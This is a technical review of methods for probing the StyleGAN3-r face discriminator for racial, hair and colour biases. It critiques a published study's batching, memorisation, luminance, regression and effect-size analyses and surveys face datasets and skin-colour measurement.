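Here n is the number of images in the group, f_ik is the value of feature k for image i, and f̄_k is the group's average for that feature. K is the number of feature values for each image, which is 8,192 in this network (512 features at 16 positions). The square root is the standard deviation of one feature across the group, and m is the average of these standard deviations over all K feature values. If a feature has the values 1, 1, 3 and 3 in four images, its standard deviation is 1. The layer attaches m to every image in the group as an extra feature, and the last few layers combine it with the other features.

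NVIDIA's *train-help.txt*, which lists the options for its training program, gives a default group size of 4. Karras and colleagues list the same value for StyleGAN3-r on FFHQ, which they trained with batches of 32 split across eight processors, four images on each.

With a batch of one, an image never differs from the group average, so m is the square root of 10⁻⁸, or 0.0001, for every photograph. This keeps photographs from influencing each other's scores, but m is hardly ever this small in training, where it would mean that four pictures were practically identical. A discriminator that had learned to treat low variety as a sign of a failing generator would give every photograph a lower score. The reduction may differ between faces because the later layers are not linear, so it may not cancel out in comparisons between groups.

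Sorting batches by group is worse. If someone scores a folder of men with buzz cuts four at a time, and then a folder of women with varied hairstyles, the men probably resemble one another more, so m is lower for them. Any effect of m on the score then applies to the whole folder and would look like a preference about hair or gender.

Larger batches don't reliably fix this, because the code puts neighbouring images in different groups. In a batch of eight, the first, third, fifth and seventh images form one group and the rest form another. If the first four show Black women and the last four show white men, each group gets two of each, whereas a batch of four would contain only Black women or only white men. The same sorted list can therefore get different scores at different batch sizes. A batch larger than four must also be a multiple of four, or the program stops with an error. If photographs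 are left over, some that already have scores can fill the final batch.

Shuffling all the photographs before each repeat gives each one random companions, whose influence averages out. Scoring each photograph beside the same three reference faces instead gives repeatable results, but they depend on which references are chosen. For example, a dark-skinned man stands out more beside three light-skinned women than a fourth light-skinned woman would, which raises m. Using several varied sets of references would reduce this problem. *Improved Techniques for Training GANs* compared photographs only with photographs and generated images only with generated images, and a probe that scores both should do the same.

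Grissom and colleagues do not say how they composed their batches. They collected the Google images with separate searches for combinations of race, gender and hairstyle, so the files could easily have been sorted by group. The layer may account for some of the differences they found between groups if they scored the files in sorted batches, but not if they shuffled the images or scored them one at a time. Repeating the measurement in random batches would settle this quickly.

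### Photographs the discriminator trained on

Overfitting gives training photographs an advantage through a form of memorisation, and the strength of this advantage depends on the size of the training set. For *Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data*, the NVIDIA team trained StyleGAN2 on subsets of FFHQ at 256 by 256 pixels and tracked the scores over time. The scores of real and generated images overlapped at first, then drifted apart on either side of zero. The smaller the subset, the sooner the generated images began to get worse. The team also studied the signal that reached the generator and found that an overfitted discriminator comes to rely on only a few features.

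Overfitting is probably milder with the full FFHQ dataset. When the team trained on all 70,000 photographs and their mirror images, every kind of augmentation made the results worse, although augmentation had helped greatly with 2,000 photographs. Some memorisation is still likely in StyleGAN3-r. In each training run, the discriminator processed 25 million real images, so it saw each photograph about 357 times, counting mirrored copies.

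The team's r_t measure gives a rough indication without any held-out photographs. It is the average sign of the discriminator's scores on the training photographs, with +1 for a positive score and −1 for a negative one. If 80% of the scores are positive, r_t is 0.6, which was the team's target. Anyone can calculate r_t for the released discriminator, but a high value could also mean that the generator has obvious faults.

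*LOGAN*, a 2017 paper by Hayes, Melis and colleagues, used memorisation to attack privacy. In the simplest version, an attacker with access to the discriminator uses it to score a collection of images, then guesses that the highest-scoring ones were in the training set. Later attacks such as *GAN-Leaks* (2020) can work without the discriminator by checking how closely the generator can reproduce a given image.

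The attack suggests that when a probe ranks photographs by score, the ranking partly reflects how well the discriminator has memorised each one. Memorisation can also differ between groups. Suppose one group's training photographs average 1.0 and another's 0.6, but held-out photographs of the same groups average 0.7 and 0.6. The gap shrinks from 0.4 to 0.1, so memorisation accounted for three quarters of the apparent preference.

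Checking for this in FFHQ would require training a new model with part of the set held back. Holding back 10% would leave only about 280 Black faces to test, based on Maluleke and colleagues' estimate that 4% of the faces in FFHQ are Black. Fresh photographs from Flickr, put through the same alignment, could be used instead without training a new model. Web images need to be checked against FFHQ, since some may already be in it.

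Anyone training a new model can also save several checkpoints, which are copies of the networks from different moments in training. This matters because scores at any one step are unstable, and NVIDIA released only one checkpoint of this model. With the default settings, the training program saves one every 200,000 images. Karras and colleagues report that a full StyleGAN3-r run takes 0.30 years on a single processor, or about two weeks on eight. Continuing briefly from the released file takes much less time and would at least show how much the group averages change from one checkpoint to the next.

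### Checklist

- Score photographs in groups of four, with shuffled companions or the same reference faces each time.
- Put every photograph through one alignment procedure and one resizing filter, and count the failed crops in each group.
- Test any preference found in training photographs on held-out ones.
- Repeat the run with new shuffles and with mirrored copies, and report the spread.
- Compare group averages across several checkpoints before attributing a difference to the model.

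## Ranking the training photographs by score

The simplest way to probe a discriminator is to score every training photograph, sort them by score, and look at both ends of the list. A researcher can start without a hypothesis or a labelled set. If the photographs at one end have something in common, such as darkness or an unusual colour, the researcher can then measure that property in every photograph and check how it varies with the score. People who train GANs sometimes use the same ranking to clean a dataset, because badly cropped faces tend to collect at the bottom.

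Grissom and colleagues ranked the FFHQ photographs by score in the first of their two studies. They write that they scored every image, but the captions of their colour plots refer to 60,000 photographs, not 70,000, probably because NVIDIA's page for the collection, *ffhq dataset*, lists the first 60,000 for training and the other 10,000 for validation. StyleGAN3-r trained on all 70,000, so the missing photographs can't serve as a held-out set.

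### The highest and lowest 100

The 100 lowest-scoring photographs were all dark. Most showed people with darker skin, although a few showed light-skinned people. The 100 highest-scoring photographs were brighter and mostly showed lighter-skinned people, many of them with pink hair.

Skin tone doesn't determine perceived race, so Grissom and colleagues had 300 raters label random samples of these faces, using categories from the US Census. White faces made up most of the top 100, which contained no Black faces. Black faces were the largest group in the bottom 100, though not a majority.

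The paper's conclusion gives the white share of the 100 highest-scoring faces as 74%, but its chart gives 72.4%. The chart also gives the Black share of the 100 lowest-scoring faces as 47.2%. All ten percentages in the chart equal a whole number of faces divided by 99.5, which is half of 199. So it seems that one face is missing, and that the raters labelled 72 of the highest-scoring faces white and 47 of the lowest-scoring faces Black.

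Seventy-two white faces in 100 is about what chance would give, since Maluleke and colleagues' raters labelled 69% of a random FFHQ sample white. The automatic classifier that Lee and colleagues applied to FFHQ labelled only 59% white, but it put another 11% in a Latino category and 4% in a Middle Eastern one, neither of which was among the Census categories. If the raters counted most of those faces as white, the expected share rises to about 74%.

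The absence of Black faces from the top is more informative. If 4% of FFHQ faces are Black, a random draw of 100 would include none only about 1.7% of the time. The bottom is far more skewed, with 47 Black faces when chance would give about four. The evidence for a racial pattern therefore comes almost entirely from the low scores, although the paper's conclusion cites the white majority among the high scores.

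### Luminance and colour across the whole set

To find out why darker-skinned faces scored low, Grissom and colleagues calculated the relative luminance of every photograph. This is its light intensity on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white):

$$Y = 0.2126R + 0.7152G + 0.0722B$$

R, G and B are the red, green and blue values, rescaled from 0 to 1. Green has the largest weight because the eye is most sensitive to it. Pure green has a luminance of 0.72, pure red 0.21 and pure blue 0.07. A pale pink with R = 1, G = 0.7 and B = 0.75 has a luminance of 0.77.

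The formula applies to amounts of light, but image files store colours on a curve that uses more of its range for dark tones. A grey stored as 0.5, on a scale where white is 1, gives off about 21% as much light as white. The paper describes rescaling the values but doesn't mention undoing the curve. Skipping that step would still give a scale from dark to light, but it could change the shape of any relationship plotted against it.

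The scores rose with luminance, a relationship Grissom and colleagues call clear and linear. They drew a regression line through the points but reported neither its slope nor a correlation coefficient, so the plot shows the direction of the trend but not how much of the variation in scores luminance accounts for. They also plotted the distribution of luminance in FFHQ and found that very bright photographs are uncommon, so the discriminator can't be scoring them highly simply because it saw so many.

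Another plot shows each photograph as a square in its mean colour, positioned by luminance and score. At the same luminance, redder squares tend to score higher than cooler ones, and several red squares score far above the rest. Grissom and colleagues also grouped the photographs by score and drew a bar for each group in its mean colour. As the score rises, the bars change smoothly from darker to lighter skin colours until the far right, where the very few photographs with exceptionally high scores have a colour unlike typical skin.

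The discriminator must respond to hue as well as luminance, because red images score high. Pure red is nearly as dark as pure blue on this scale, so the luminance trend alone would give a strongly red photograph a low score.

The paper also takes these plots as evidence that lighter skin scores higher, but the measurements do not establish this. The colours are averages over whole photographs, including hair, clothes and background, and nobody rated skin tone across the full dataset. Each bar also averages a group of photographs, which hides how much they vary. Two neighbouring bars can have different colours even though most of the photographs in either would fit equally well in the other.

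### Rare colours and the word "pathological"

Grissom and colleagues call the preference for pink and red "pathological" and compare it to the hallucinations of other kinds of models. They argue that pink hair and very red images are uncommon in FFHQ, so the frequency of these colours in the training data can't explain their high scores. They suggest that the discriminator may have learned to associate pink with lighter skin.

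The argument depends on the assumption that a healthy discriminator would give its highest scores to the most common images. The density ratio gives a reason to doubt this, though the objection is this report's own analysis and not a published rebuttal. If pink hair appears in 0.2% of the photographs but only 0.02% of the generated faces, an ideal discriminator would give real pink-haired faces an average score of at least log 10, or 2.3. If brown hair appears in 50% of the photographs and 52% of the generated faces, its share contributes only −0.04 to the average score of real brown-haired faces.

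The photographs that an ideal discriminator scores highest should show rare things that the generator hasn't learned. If a generator produced brown hair a tenth as often as it should, 5% of its faces would have it instead of 50%, and training would soon correct such a large error. The same tenfold shortfall in pink hair would affect fewer than two faces in a thousand, so it could easily survive to the end of training.

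Lee and colleagues found something similar with other GANs. The CelebA photographs with the highest discrepancy scores included people with unusual hair colours, and those from CIFAR-10 included vivid images. For each dataset, they also compared the pixel intensities of 100 high-scoring photographs, 100 low-scoring photographs and 100 generated images. The generated images' intensities were close to those of the low-scoring photographs and very different from those of the high-scoring ones. Because the discrepancy score also depends on fluctuation, these results aren't directly comparable with those for StyleGAN3-r, but they make pink hair at the top of the FFHQ ranking less surprising.

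The preference could still be a fault. If StyleGAN3-r's generator produces pink hair as often as FFHQ contains it, the high scores can't be due to the generator producing it too rarely. They might be due to memorisation, since the discriminator could easily recognise a few vivid photographs after hundreds of repetitions. Counting generated faces would help to distinguish these explanations. At a rate of 0.2%, a sample of 60,000 should include about 120 people with pink hair, while a generator that produced it a tenth as often would give about 12. For redness, software could count the generated images whose mean colour is as red as that of the highest-scoring photographs.

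### The low scores of dark photographs

The other end of the list is much harder to explain with the density ratio. An ideal discriminator would give dark photographs negative average scores only if dark images were more common in the generator's output than in FFHQ. Because scores rise with luminance across the whole dataset, the simplest version of this explanation is that the generated images are generally too dark.

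We can calculate how much darker the generated images would need to be. Suppose the ideal score depends only on luminance and rises by 5 from black to white, and the luminance of the photographs follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1. The generated images would then have the same distribution, shifted down by 5 × 0.1², or 0.05. The generator could correct this error by brightening all its images slightly, and the discriminator's scores would push it to do so, so the error would be unlikely to persist throughout a long training run.

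The trend towards lower scores for darker photographs may be specific to the one checkpoint that NVIDIA released. If the generator was making slightly dark images at that checkpoint, the trend would weaken or reverse at others. If the trend appeared at every checkpoint and the generator's images were no darker than the photographs, that would support the interpretation in Grissom and colleagues that the discriminator penalises darkness itself.

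A more mundane explanation is also possible, because the scores in the paper's plots run from about 0 to 200, which is extraordinarily high for a discriminator trained with this loss. If the score is read as a log density ratio, a score of 100 means that an image is about 10⁴³ times as common among the photographs as in the generator's output. Scores in practice needn't be well calibrated, but training does little to push them this high. A photograph with a score of 10 already adds less than 0.0001 to the loss, and the R1 penalty discourages the steep slopes that very high scores usually require.

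Grissom and colleagues may have rescaled the scores for their plots, or they may have given the discriminator pixel values from 0 to 255 instead of −1 to 1. The paper doesn't describe the input scaling. The network's layers mostly multiply and add, and the leaky ReLU function between them only shrinks negative numbers, so making the input 100 times as large tends to make the output roughly 100 times as large. With unscaled values, black is 0 and white is 255, so bright photographs give the network much larger inputs than dark ones. If large inputs raise the score, this alone could produce a rising trend with dark photographs at the bottom.

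This is a conjecture, but anyone with the released model can check it by scoring the same photographs using both ranges and seeing which one gives scores between 0 and 200. This should be the first check on the luminance result, because a mistake in the range could also have produced much of the apparent racial pattern.

If correctly scaled scores still rise with luminance, the next step is to measure the luminance of the generated images. One can draw perhaps 60,000 images, without truncation, from the generator trained with the discriminator, and sort them and the photographs into narrow luminance bands. The scores in each band can then be compared with the natural logarithm of the ratio between the band's share of the photographs and its share of the generated images. For example, if images darker than 0.2 make up 3% of the photographs and 6% of the generated images, the logarithm is −0.69,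 and somewhat low scores for dark photographs would be justified.

If dark images made up the same share of the training photographs as of the generated images, an average score well below 0 for dark photographs would count against the density-ratio explanation, provided the scores are reasonably well calibrated. Software can measure luminance, so this test needs no human raters and is much cheaper than the equivalent test for perceived race.

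### What the extremes leave out

The two ends of the list contain very few of the photographs. If 4% of the 60,000 faces are Black, the set includes about 2,400 Black faces, and the 47 in the bottom group are 2% of them. The scores of the other 98% could follow different patterns.

Black faces may score lower across the board. If the scores of Black faces and of all other faces followed normal distributions with the same spread, 47 Black faces at the bottom would imply a large gap between the averages, about one standard deviation. But the same 47 could also appear there if 98% of Black faces scored just like everyone else's and the remaining 2% were exceptionally dark photographs. In that case, we would expect about four Black faces in the top 100. There are none, which counts somewhat against this second explanation. Labelling faces from the middle of the ranking would be a much better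 way to distinguish the two.

The top and bottom of the ranking also overrepresent groups whose scores vary widely. Suppose two groups have the same average score, but one group's standard deviation is 1.5 times the other's. A member of the more variable group is then about 17 times as likely to score more than three of the other group's standard deviations above the average, and the same is true below it. Since rare features tend to have less stable scores, some of the pink-haired faces may be at the top partly by luck. Repeating the ranking at several checkpoints would show which photographs stay at the top.

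Whole-image luminance has a different weakness because it combines skin, background and exposure in one number. If a face fills 40% of the picture, a dark-skinned face with a luminance of 0.3 against a bright wall of 0.8 gives an average of 0.60. A light-skinned face of 0.6 in a dark room of 0.2 gives 0.36, so the picture of the lighter-skinned person is darker. Software that outlines the face could measure skin and background separately, but the skin measurement would still depend on the lighting and the camera's exposure.

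The ranking also treats race as the dependent variable, as Grissom and colleagues acknowledge. Raters labelled only faces already selected by their discriminator scores, so the labels show how many low-scoring faces were Black, but not how Black faces scored in general. To estimate that within FFHQ, researchers could draw 200 photographs at random from each tenth of the ranking and have raters label all 2,000. If 4% of the faces are Black, the sample would include about 80 of them, enough for a rough comparison of average scores. Grissom and colleagues instead collected new photographs and sorted them by perceived race before comparing their scores.

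## Scoring labelled sets of faces

To probe a discriminator with a labelled set, a researcher chooses the groups, collects new photographs for each, has people confirm the labels, and then scores the faces. The labels therefore can't depend on the scores, and a group that makes up 4% of FFHQ can be as large in the test as any other. However, any other difference between the groups' photographs, such as lighting, also affects the comparison.

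### The photographs and their labels

For their second study, Grissom and colleagues collected faces from Google Image Search. They searched for men and women of each of three perceived races (Asian, Black and white) "with long hair" and "with buzz cut". They also searched for "Black men with locs" (ropelike strands of hair). They explain that searches for Black men with short hair gave inconsistent results because people disagree about what counts as short. Locs are usually long, though, so it is unclear how this search solved the problem.

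They then recruited people through Prolific, a website for finding study participants, to label the images. Participants assigned each face a race from the US Census categories and marked the hair as long or short. They also rated properties from 1 to 7, including skin tone (higher meant darker), hair length, and how Afrocentric, Asiocentric or Eurocentric the face looked, meaning how strongly it fit people's idea of African, Asian or European features.

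Grissom and colleagues dropped every image for which fewer than two thirds of the raters agreed on race, removed obvious mistakes by hand, and cropped the remaining images to show only the face. The final set had 1,043 images, with at least 50 for each of the 12 combinations of race, gender and hair length. The paper doesn't list the size of each group, so some may be much larger than others.

The strictness of the two-thirds rule depends on the number of raters per image, which the paper doesn't give. If raters picked at random from three categories, at least two-thirds of them would agree 78% of the time with three raters per image, but only 13% of the time with nine. The agreement rule alone doesn't guarantee that the labels are sound, but most of them probably are, since the participants were presumably not guessing.

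Kärkkäinen and Joo (2019), in *FairFace*, similarly accepted a label if two of three workers agreed. If all three differed, they asked three more workers and discarded the image if those also failed to agree. They still considered the labels noisy, so they trained a classifier on them and rechecked by hand every image where the classifier's prediction differed from the label.

Agreement rules also remove faces that people find hard to categorise. The remaining faces fit their categories unusually well, so the groups may differ more in the labelled set than they do as a whole.

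### Scores by race, gender and hair length

Short-haired white men scored highest. Most of their scores were near the top of the range, with a long tail of lower ones. Among men of all three races, those with long hair scored lower than those with short hair. The difference was smallest for Asian men and large for Black and white men. Long-haired Black men had the lowest scores of any group. Their scores also had the highest entropy, the paper's measure of dispersion, which is high when values spread evenly over a wide range and low when they cluster.

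Hair length made little difference to the scores of Asian and white women, but Black women scored lower with long hair than with short hair. All the women's groups had a long tail of low scores.

Grissom and colleagues predicted that the discriminator would score short hair lower than long hair, but they found the opposite. They based the prediction on the typical face from a StyleGAN generator and on psychological research about social prototypes, the people who come to mind as typical members of a category. In that research, Americans tend to picture a white man as the typical person, whereas the typical StyleGAN face is a white woman's.

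They also state the hypothesis another way, predicting that gender-atypical hairstyles would "attenuate the results". If this means that hair unusual for a person's gender should lower the score, only the men's results support the prediction.

To explain the reversal, they suggest that the discriminator may depend on the contours of the face, which long hair can cover. They propose testing short styles that also hide part of the face, such as bowl cuts. This is a sensible test, but the explanation doesn't account for why Asian and white women's scores barely changed, since long hair can cover a woman's face as easily as a man's. Rarity doesn't explain the pattern either. Women with buzz cuts are probably rare in FFHQ too, but their scores were no lower than those of long-haired women.

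### The regression on colour

Regression estimates how the score changes with one property when the other properties in the model stay the same. Grissom and colleagues began with the average red, green and blue values of each image:

$$y_i \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu_i,\sigma), \qquad \mu_i=\beta_0+\beta_r r_i+\beta_g g_i+\beta_b b_i$$

Here y_i is the score of image i, and r_i, g_i and b_i are its average colour values. To get the predicted score μ_i, the model multiplies each colour value by a weight β and adds the results to a constant, β₀. The symbol 𝒩 means that the actual scores follow a normal distribution around the prediction, with standard deviation σ.

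The regression is Bayesian, so it gives a range of plausible values for each weight instead of a single best estimate. It starts with a prior, a distribution that describes how plausible each value is before anyone looks at the data. Grissom and colleagues centred the priors for the three colours on zero, so that positive and negative effects started out equally plausible. Combining the prior with the data gives an updated distribution, the posterior. They approximated the posterior by drawing 50,000 samples in each of ten runs.

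A 95% highest-density interval, or HDI, is the narrowest range that contains 95% of the posterior. If the posterior for a weight is a normal distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5, the interval runs from about 1 to 3. If the whole interval is above zero, the weight is very likely positive, provided the model describes the data reasonably well.

Red had a strongly positive weight, blue a smaller positive one, and green a negative one. The green weight describes how the score changes when green rises while red and blue stay fixed, which changes the image's colour as well as its brightness. A negative green weight is therefore consistent with the ranking of the training photographs, where scores rose with luminance, even though green accounts for most of luminance.

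Suppose the weights are +2 for red, −1 for green and +0.5 for blue, made-up numbers with the same signs as the published results. Adding 0.1 to all three channels brightens an image and raises its score by 0.2 − 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.15. Adding 0.1 to green alone also brightens it but lowers the score by 0.1. Real photographs tend to get brighter or darker in all three channels at once, so scores can rise with luminance even though the green weight is negative.

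The same weights would favour pink. A pale pink with values of 1, 0.7 and 0.75 has a luminance of 0.77, and its colour contributes 2 − 0.7 + 0.375, or about 1.68, to the score. A grey of the same luminance has 0.77 in every channel and contributes about 1.15. The colour regression therefore agrees with the earlier finding that pink and red photographs scored unusually high.

Grissom and colleagues call their priors "fairly neutral", but whether they are depends on the units of the colour values. Under the priors, a typical weight is around 1 in size, although the model can adjust this to fit the data. If colour values run from 0 to 1, a weight of 1 can move the score by at most one point, which is tiny on the 0 to 200 scale of the earlier plots. The priors would then pull the weights towards zero. If colour values run from 0 to 255, the same weight can move the score by up to 255 points,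 and the priors hardly restrict it. The paper doesn't state the units for this regression. Refitting the model with much wider priors would show whether the priors affect the results.

### The regression on ratings

The other regression replaces colour with the participants' ratings. Long hair and dark skin lowered the score the most. Eurocentricity had a positive weight, and Afrocentricity's weight was far lower. The interval for femininity was positive, while masculinity was close to neutral, leaning slightly negative.

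Grissom and colleagues describe this model as robust because the priors for its weights have heavy tails, which allow an occasional very large weight. The scores still follow a normal distribution in the model, so a few extreme scores can strongly affect the result. This is a concern in this dataset because all the women's groups had long tails of low scores. A model that also used a heavy-tailed distribution for the scores would be less sensitive to extreme scores.

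The model also has only one weight for hair length, which applies to everyone. Suppose long hair lowers men's scores by 4 points and doesn't affect women's. With equal numbers of men and women, the model would wrongly estimate a 2-point reduction for both. A model that lets the effect of hair vary with race and gender would match the plotted results much better.

The effects of properties that tend to occur together are also hard to separate. Faces that raters consider Afrocentric usually have darker skin, so few faces in the data are high on one scale and low on the other. If the two ratings had a correlation of 0.9, each weight would be about 2.3 times as uncertain as it would be if they were uncorrelated. A model that gave skin tone a large weight and Afrocentricity a small one might then fit the scores almost as well as a model that did the reverse. Grissom and colleagues acknowledge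 that many of the variables are correlated and present the regressions as corroborating evidence.

A more basic limitation is that neither regression includes both colour and ratings. If darker photographs score lower, the ratings model can give dark skin a negative weight even if the discriminator responds only to the picture's average colour. Testing whether perceived race matters beyond colour requires a model that includes both sets of variables.

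### The decision trees

Grissom and colleagues combined colour and ratings in two decision trees. A decision tree predicts a score by repeatedly splitting the images in two, for example into those with an average red value above 0.5 and those below it. Each split is the one that most improves the prediction. The researchers used 50 images for each combination of race and gender, 300 in total, and limited the trees to a depth of 5.

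Red was at the top of the tree and at every lower level. Blue and masculinity appeared from level 2 downwards, Eurocentricity at level 3, and green, Afrocentricity and skin tone only at level 4. Grissom and colleagues conclude that average colour doesn't explain all the effects. They support this with a plot of faces grouped by skin tone and redness, in which redness doesn't fully account for the lower scores of Black faces and men.

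This is weak evidence for an effect of race beyond colour. If every split divides the images evenly, a split at level 3 works with about 38 images and a split at level 4 with about 19. Groups this small can easily produce a useful-looking split by chance. Grissom and colleagues don't report how well the trees predict scores for images not used to fit them. Repeating the procedure with many random samples of 300, and testing each tree on the remaining images, would show which splits are dependable.

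The trees did not use hair length, even though long hair had one of the most negative weights in the ratings regression. Part of the effect of long hair may therefore come from its colour. If dark hair with a red value of 0.15 replaces skin with a value of 0.7 over a fifth of a crop, the average red value falls by 0.11. Colour can't be the whole explanation, because it should also lower the scores of Asian women with long dark hair. The trees may also have missed a real effect, since hair length seems to matter for some groups and not for others.

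### Differences between the photographs

The searches may have returned different kinds of photographs as well as different people. A search for men with buzz cuts could bring up barbershop pictures with bright lighting and a plain background, while a search for long-haired men might return more outdoor portraits or album covers. A difference in score between the two groups could then come from the photography. Kärkkäinen and Joo warn that searches like "Asian boy" may return stereotypical faces or favour celebrities. Ma, Correll and Wittenbrink (2015) note in *The Chicago face database* that pictures from online sources vary widely in lighting, clothing, gaze and resolution.

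The search for locs adds a difference in hairstyle. If many of the long-haired Black men had locs while most of the long-haired white men had loose hair, comparing the two groups mixes the effect of race with the effects of hair texture and shape. If the long-haired Black men also had very different hairstyles from one another, that may help explain why their scores were so spread out. Comparing Black men with locs to Black men with other long hairstyles could test this.

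The tight crops may also account for part of the hair effect. Grissom and colleagues could check this by putting the original pictures through FFHQ's alignment procedure and scoring them again.

### The size of the differences

The paper shows the distributions as smooth curves and describes some differences as "huge", but it doesn't give the groups' average scores or any standard measure of effect size. One common measure is Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. Another is the probability that a randomly chosen face from one group outscores a randomly chosen face from the other. This probability suits discriminators especially well because it depends only on the order of the scores, so recalibrating them doesn't change it.

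The table gives both measures for two groups with normally distributed scores and the same spread. The last column is the number of faces each group needs for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, approximated as n = 15.7/d².

| Difference in standard deviations (d) | Chance that a face from the higher group outscores one from the lower | Faces needed per group |
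|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 56% | 393 |
| 0.3 | 58% | 175 |
| 0.5 | 64% | 63 |
| 0.8 | 71% | 25 |

With 50 faces in each group, a study can reliably detect only differences of about 0.56 standard deviations or more. That may be enough to detect the large drop among white and Black men, but the results for Asian and white women are less certain. Even if two groups of 50 had the same average score, the true difference could be as large as 0.39 standard deviations in either direction. The data therefore don't rule out a moderate effect of hair length for these women.

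It takes even more images to test whether long hair lowers Black men's scores more than white men's, because the estimate combines the uncertainty from four groups. Detecting a difference of 0.5 between the two drops would require about 126 faces in each group.

Twelve groups allow 66 pairwise comparisons. Even if the groups did not really differ, about three of these would be significant at the 5% level by chance. Choosing a few comparisons before scoring the images, and reporting all of them, avoids this problem.

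### Measuring skin colour

People's ratings of skin tone partly reflect the race of the person they are rating. Cook, Howard and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Colorimetric skin tone scale for improved accuracy and reduced perceptual bias* by comparing people's judgements with measurements from a colorimeter, a hand-held sensor that records the colour of a small patch of skin under fixed light. They measured four Black and four white people, then asked 1,523 volunteers to match photographs of them to a palette of ten skin colours.

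The volunteers chose darker colours for Black people than for white people with the same measured skin lightness. The difference was equivalent to 13.3 units of lightness on one palette and 17.6 on another. In a related study of more than 1,700 people, measured skin lightness ranged from about 30 to 70, so the effect was at least a third of that range. It appeared among raters of every race and with photographs from all three cameras. The photographs showed only eight people, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain, but a shift this large could easily affect a regression. The negative weight that Grissom and colleagues found for dark skin may partly reflect how raters perceived race.

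Cook and colleagues also found that raters partly compensate for the camera. Faces from one camera were 21.7 units darker on average than those from another, but this shifted the ratings by the equivalent of only 2.4 to 3.9 units. Such compensation helps when describing a person, but a discriminator receives the pixels as the camera recorded them. So two photographs with the same skin-tone rating can differ greatly in the colours the network processes.

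Software can measure those colours directly. Thong, Joniak and Xiang (2023), in *Beyond Skin Tone*, outlined the skin in each photograph and measured its colour in CIELAB, a colour system that approximates human vision. Its value L* gives lightness from 0 (black) to 100 (white), a* runs from green to red, and b* runs from blue to yellow. They summarised skin colour with L* and the hue angle:

$$h^*=\arctan(b^*/a^*)$$

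The hue angle of skin usually lies between 0° (red) and 90° (yellow). Skin with an a* of 15 and a b* of 20 has a hue angle of about 53°. If a* falls to 12, the skin is less red and the angle rises to about 59°. Thong and colleagues count skin as light when L* is above 60 and as yellow when the angle is above 55°.

Many earlier studies, including Kärkkäinen and Joo's, used the individual typology angle instead, which is arctan((L* − 50)/b*). This formula leaves out a*, which measures redness, so it is a poor choice for probing StyleGAN3-r, whose scores appear to depend heavily on red. Continuous colour measurements have become more common in other research on bias, including *Fairness-Aware Grouping for Continuous Sensitive Variables* (2025) and *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026).

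Warm lighting or make-up can change the skin colour measured from pixels. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestrio, 2026) reduces this problem by using the background to correct the colour balance before measuring the skin. For a discriminator, it would be useful to record both the uncorrected colour, which the network receives, and the corrected colour, which is closer to the person's actual skin. If scores varied with the uncorrected colour but not with the corrected one, lighting would be a better explanation than skin.

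A generator that made too many dark-skinned faces could justify low scores for them. Thong and colleagues also compared 70,000 FFHQ photographs with 10,000 images from a StyleGAN3 model trained on FFHQ, and found almost the same proportions of dark and red skin in both. Faces with dark skin made up 33.74% of the photographs and 33.49% of the generated images, and faces with red skin made up 81.87% and 81.76%, respectively.

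With these shares, the logarithm of the density ratio for dark skin is about 0.01, and sampling error could move it only as far as about −0.02 or 0.04. An ideal discriminator would therefore give dark-skinned FFHQ photographs an average score of about zero or higher. If StyleGAN3-r's discriminator gives them clearly negative scores, the generator's output doesn't justify those scores. The main caveat is that these categories describe colour in the photograph. A third of FFHQ counts as dark although raters labelled only 4% of its faces Black, so the category must include many people of other races, some of them probably photographed in dim light.

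### Existing collections of faces

The Chicago Face Database avoids many of the problems of web photographs. Ma and colleagues photographed volunteers who had read a consent and release form for research use. Everyone wore the same grey T-shirt and sat at a fixed distance from the camera, under the same lamps and in front of a white backdrop. The 2015 paper describes 158 people: 37 Black men, 48 Black women, 36 white men and 37 white women. The photographs are large enough that a face needs little or no enlargement for StyleGAN3-r.

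These pictures look very different from ordinary Flickr portraits, so their scores may all be unusual. The plain white background would probably raise their luminance, for example. This is less of a problem for comparisons within the database, because every picture has the same background. But Ma and colleagues also used Photoshop to remove earrings, piercings and facial hair. This retouching could affect some groups' scores more than others', partly because facial hair is much more common among men.

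Some of the database's 1-to-7 ratings don't suit the kind of regression used in the StyleGAN3-r study. Raters judged masculinity and femininity relative to other people of the same race and gender, so a woman and a man can have the same masculinity rating without looking equally masculine. The raters didn't judge hair length, so a researcher interested in it would need to collect new ratings.

Thong and colleagues combined an expanded version of the database with a set of Indian faces, totalling 739 people: 197 Black, 183 white, 142 Indian, 109 Asian and 108 Latino. Comparing all the Black faces with all the white ones would reliably detect a difference as small as about 0.29 standard deviations. According to the University of Chicago's *Chicago Face Database* page, researchers can use the database free of charge for non-commercial work but can't redistribute the photographs.

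They used this set to test Twitter's former picture-cropping software. They gave it 22,500 images that each contained two faces and recorded which face it kept. The results showed a 60.73% preference for lighter skin over darker skin and a 58.25% preference for redder skin over yellower skin. The software was not a GAN discriminator, so the test doesn't confirm the StyleGAN3-r findings, but it does show that a labelled set can produce easily interpreted results and that skin hue can matter as well as lightness.

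FairFace is much larger, with 108,501 images in seven racial groups. Kärkkäinen and Joo detected faces in a huge collection of Flickr photographs without using search terms, which avoids much of the selection problem. But they accepted faces as small as 50 by 50 pixels, and enlarging those to 1024 by 1024 would produce very blurred images. FFHQ also comes from Flickr, so some of the same photographs could appear in both sets. Anyone probing the discriminator with FairFace would need to remove any duplicates and keep only the largest faces.

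A newer option is Sony's Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), described in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025). FHIBE contains 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. The people photographed gave informed consent, were paid and can withdraw their pictures at any time. They also reported their own ancestry, pronouns, hairstyle and skin tone. Sony provides a version with 8,370 cropped and aligned faces, but a probe should still use FFHQ's own alignment.

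FHIBE is useful for probing mainly because it contains about six photographs of each main participant, often taken under different conditions. A researcher can compare a person's score in bright light with the same person's score in dim light, so differences between people don't affect the result. For comparisons between groups, however, six photographs of one person provide less information than one photograph each of six people. If scores for the same person had a correlation of 0.5, then 600 photographs of 100 people would be about as informative as one photograph each of 171 people.

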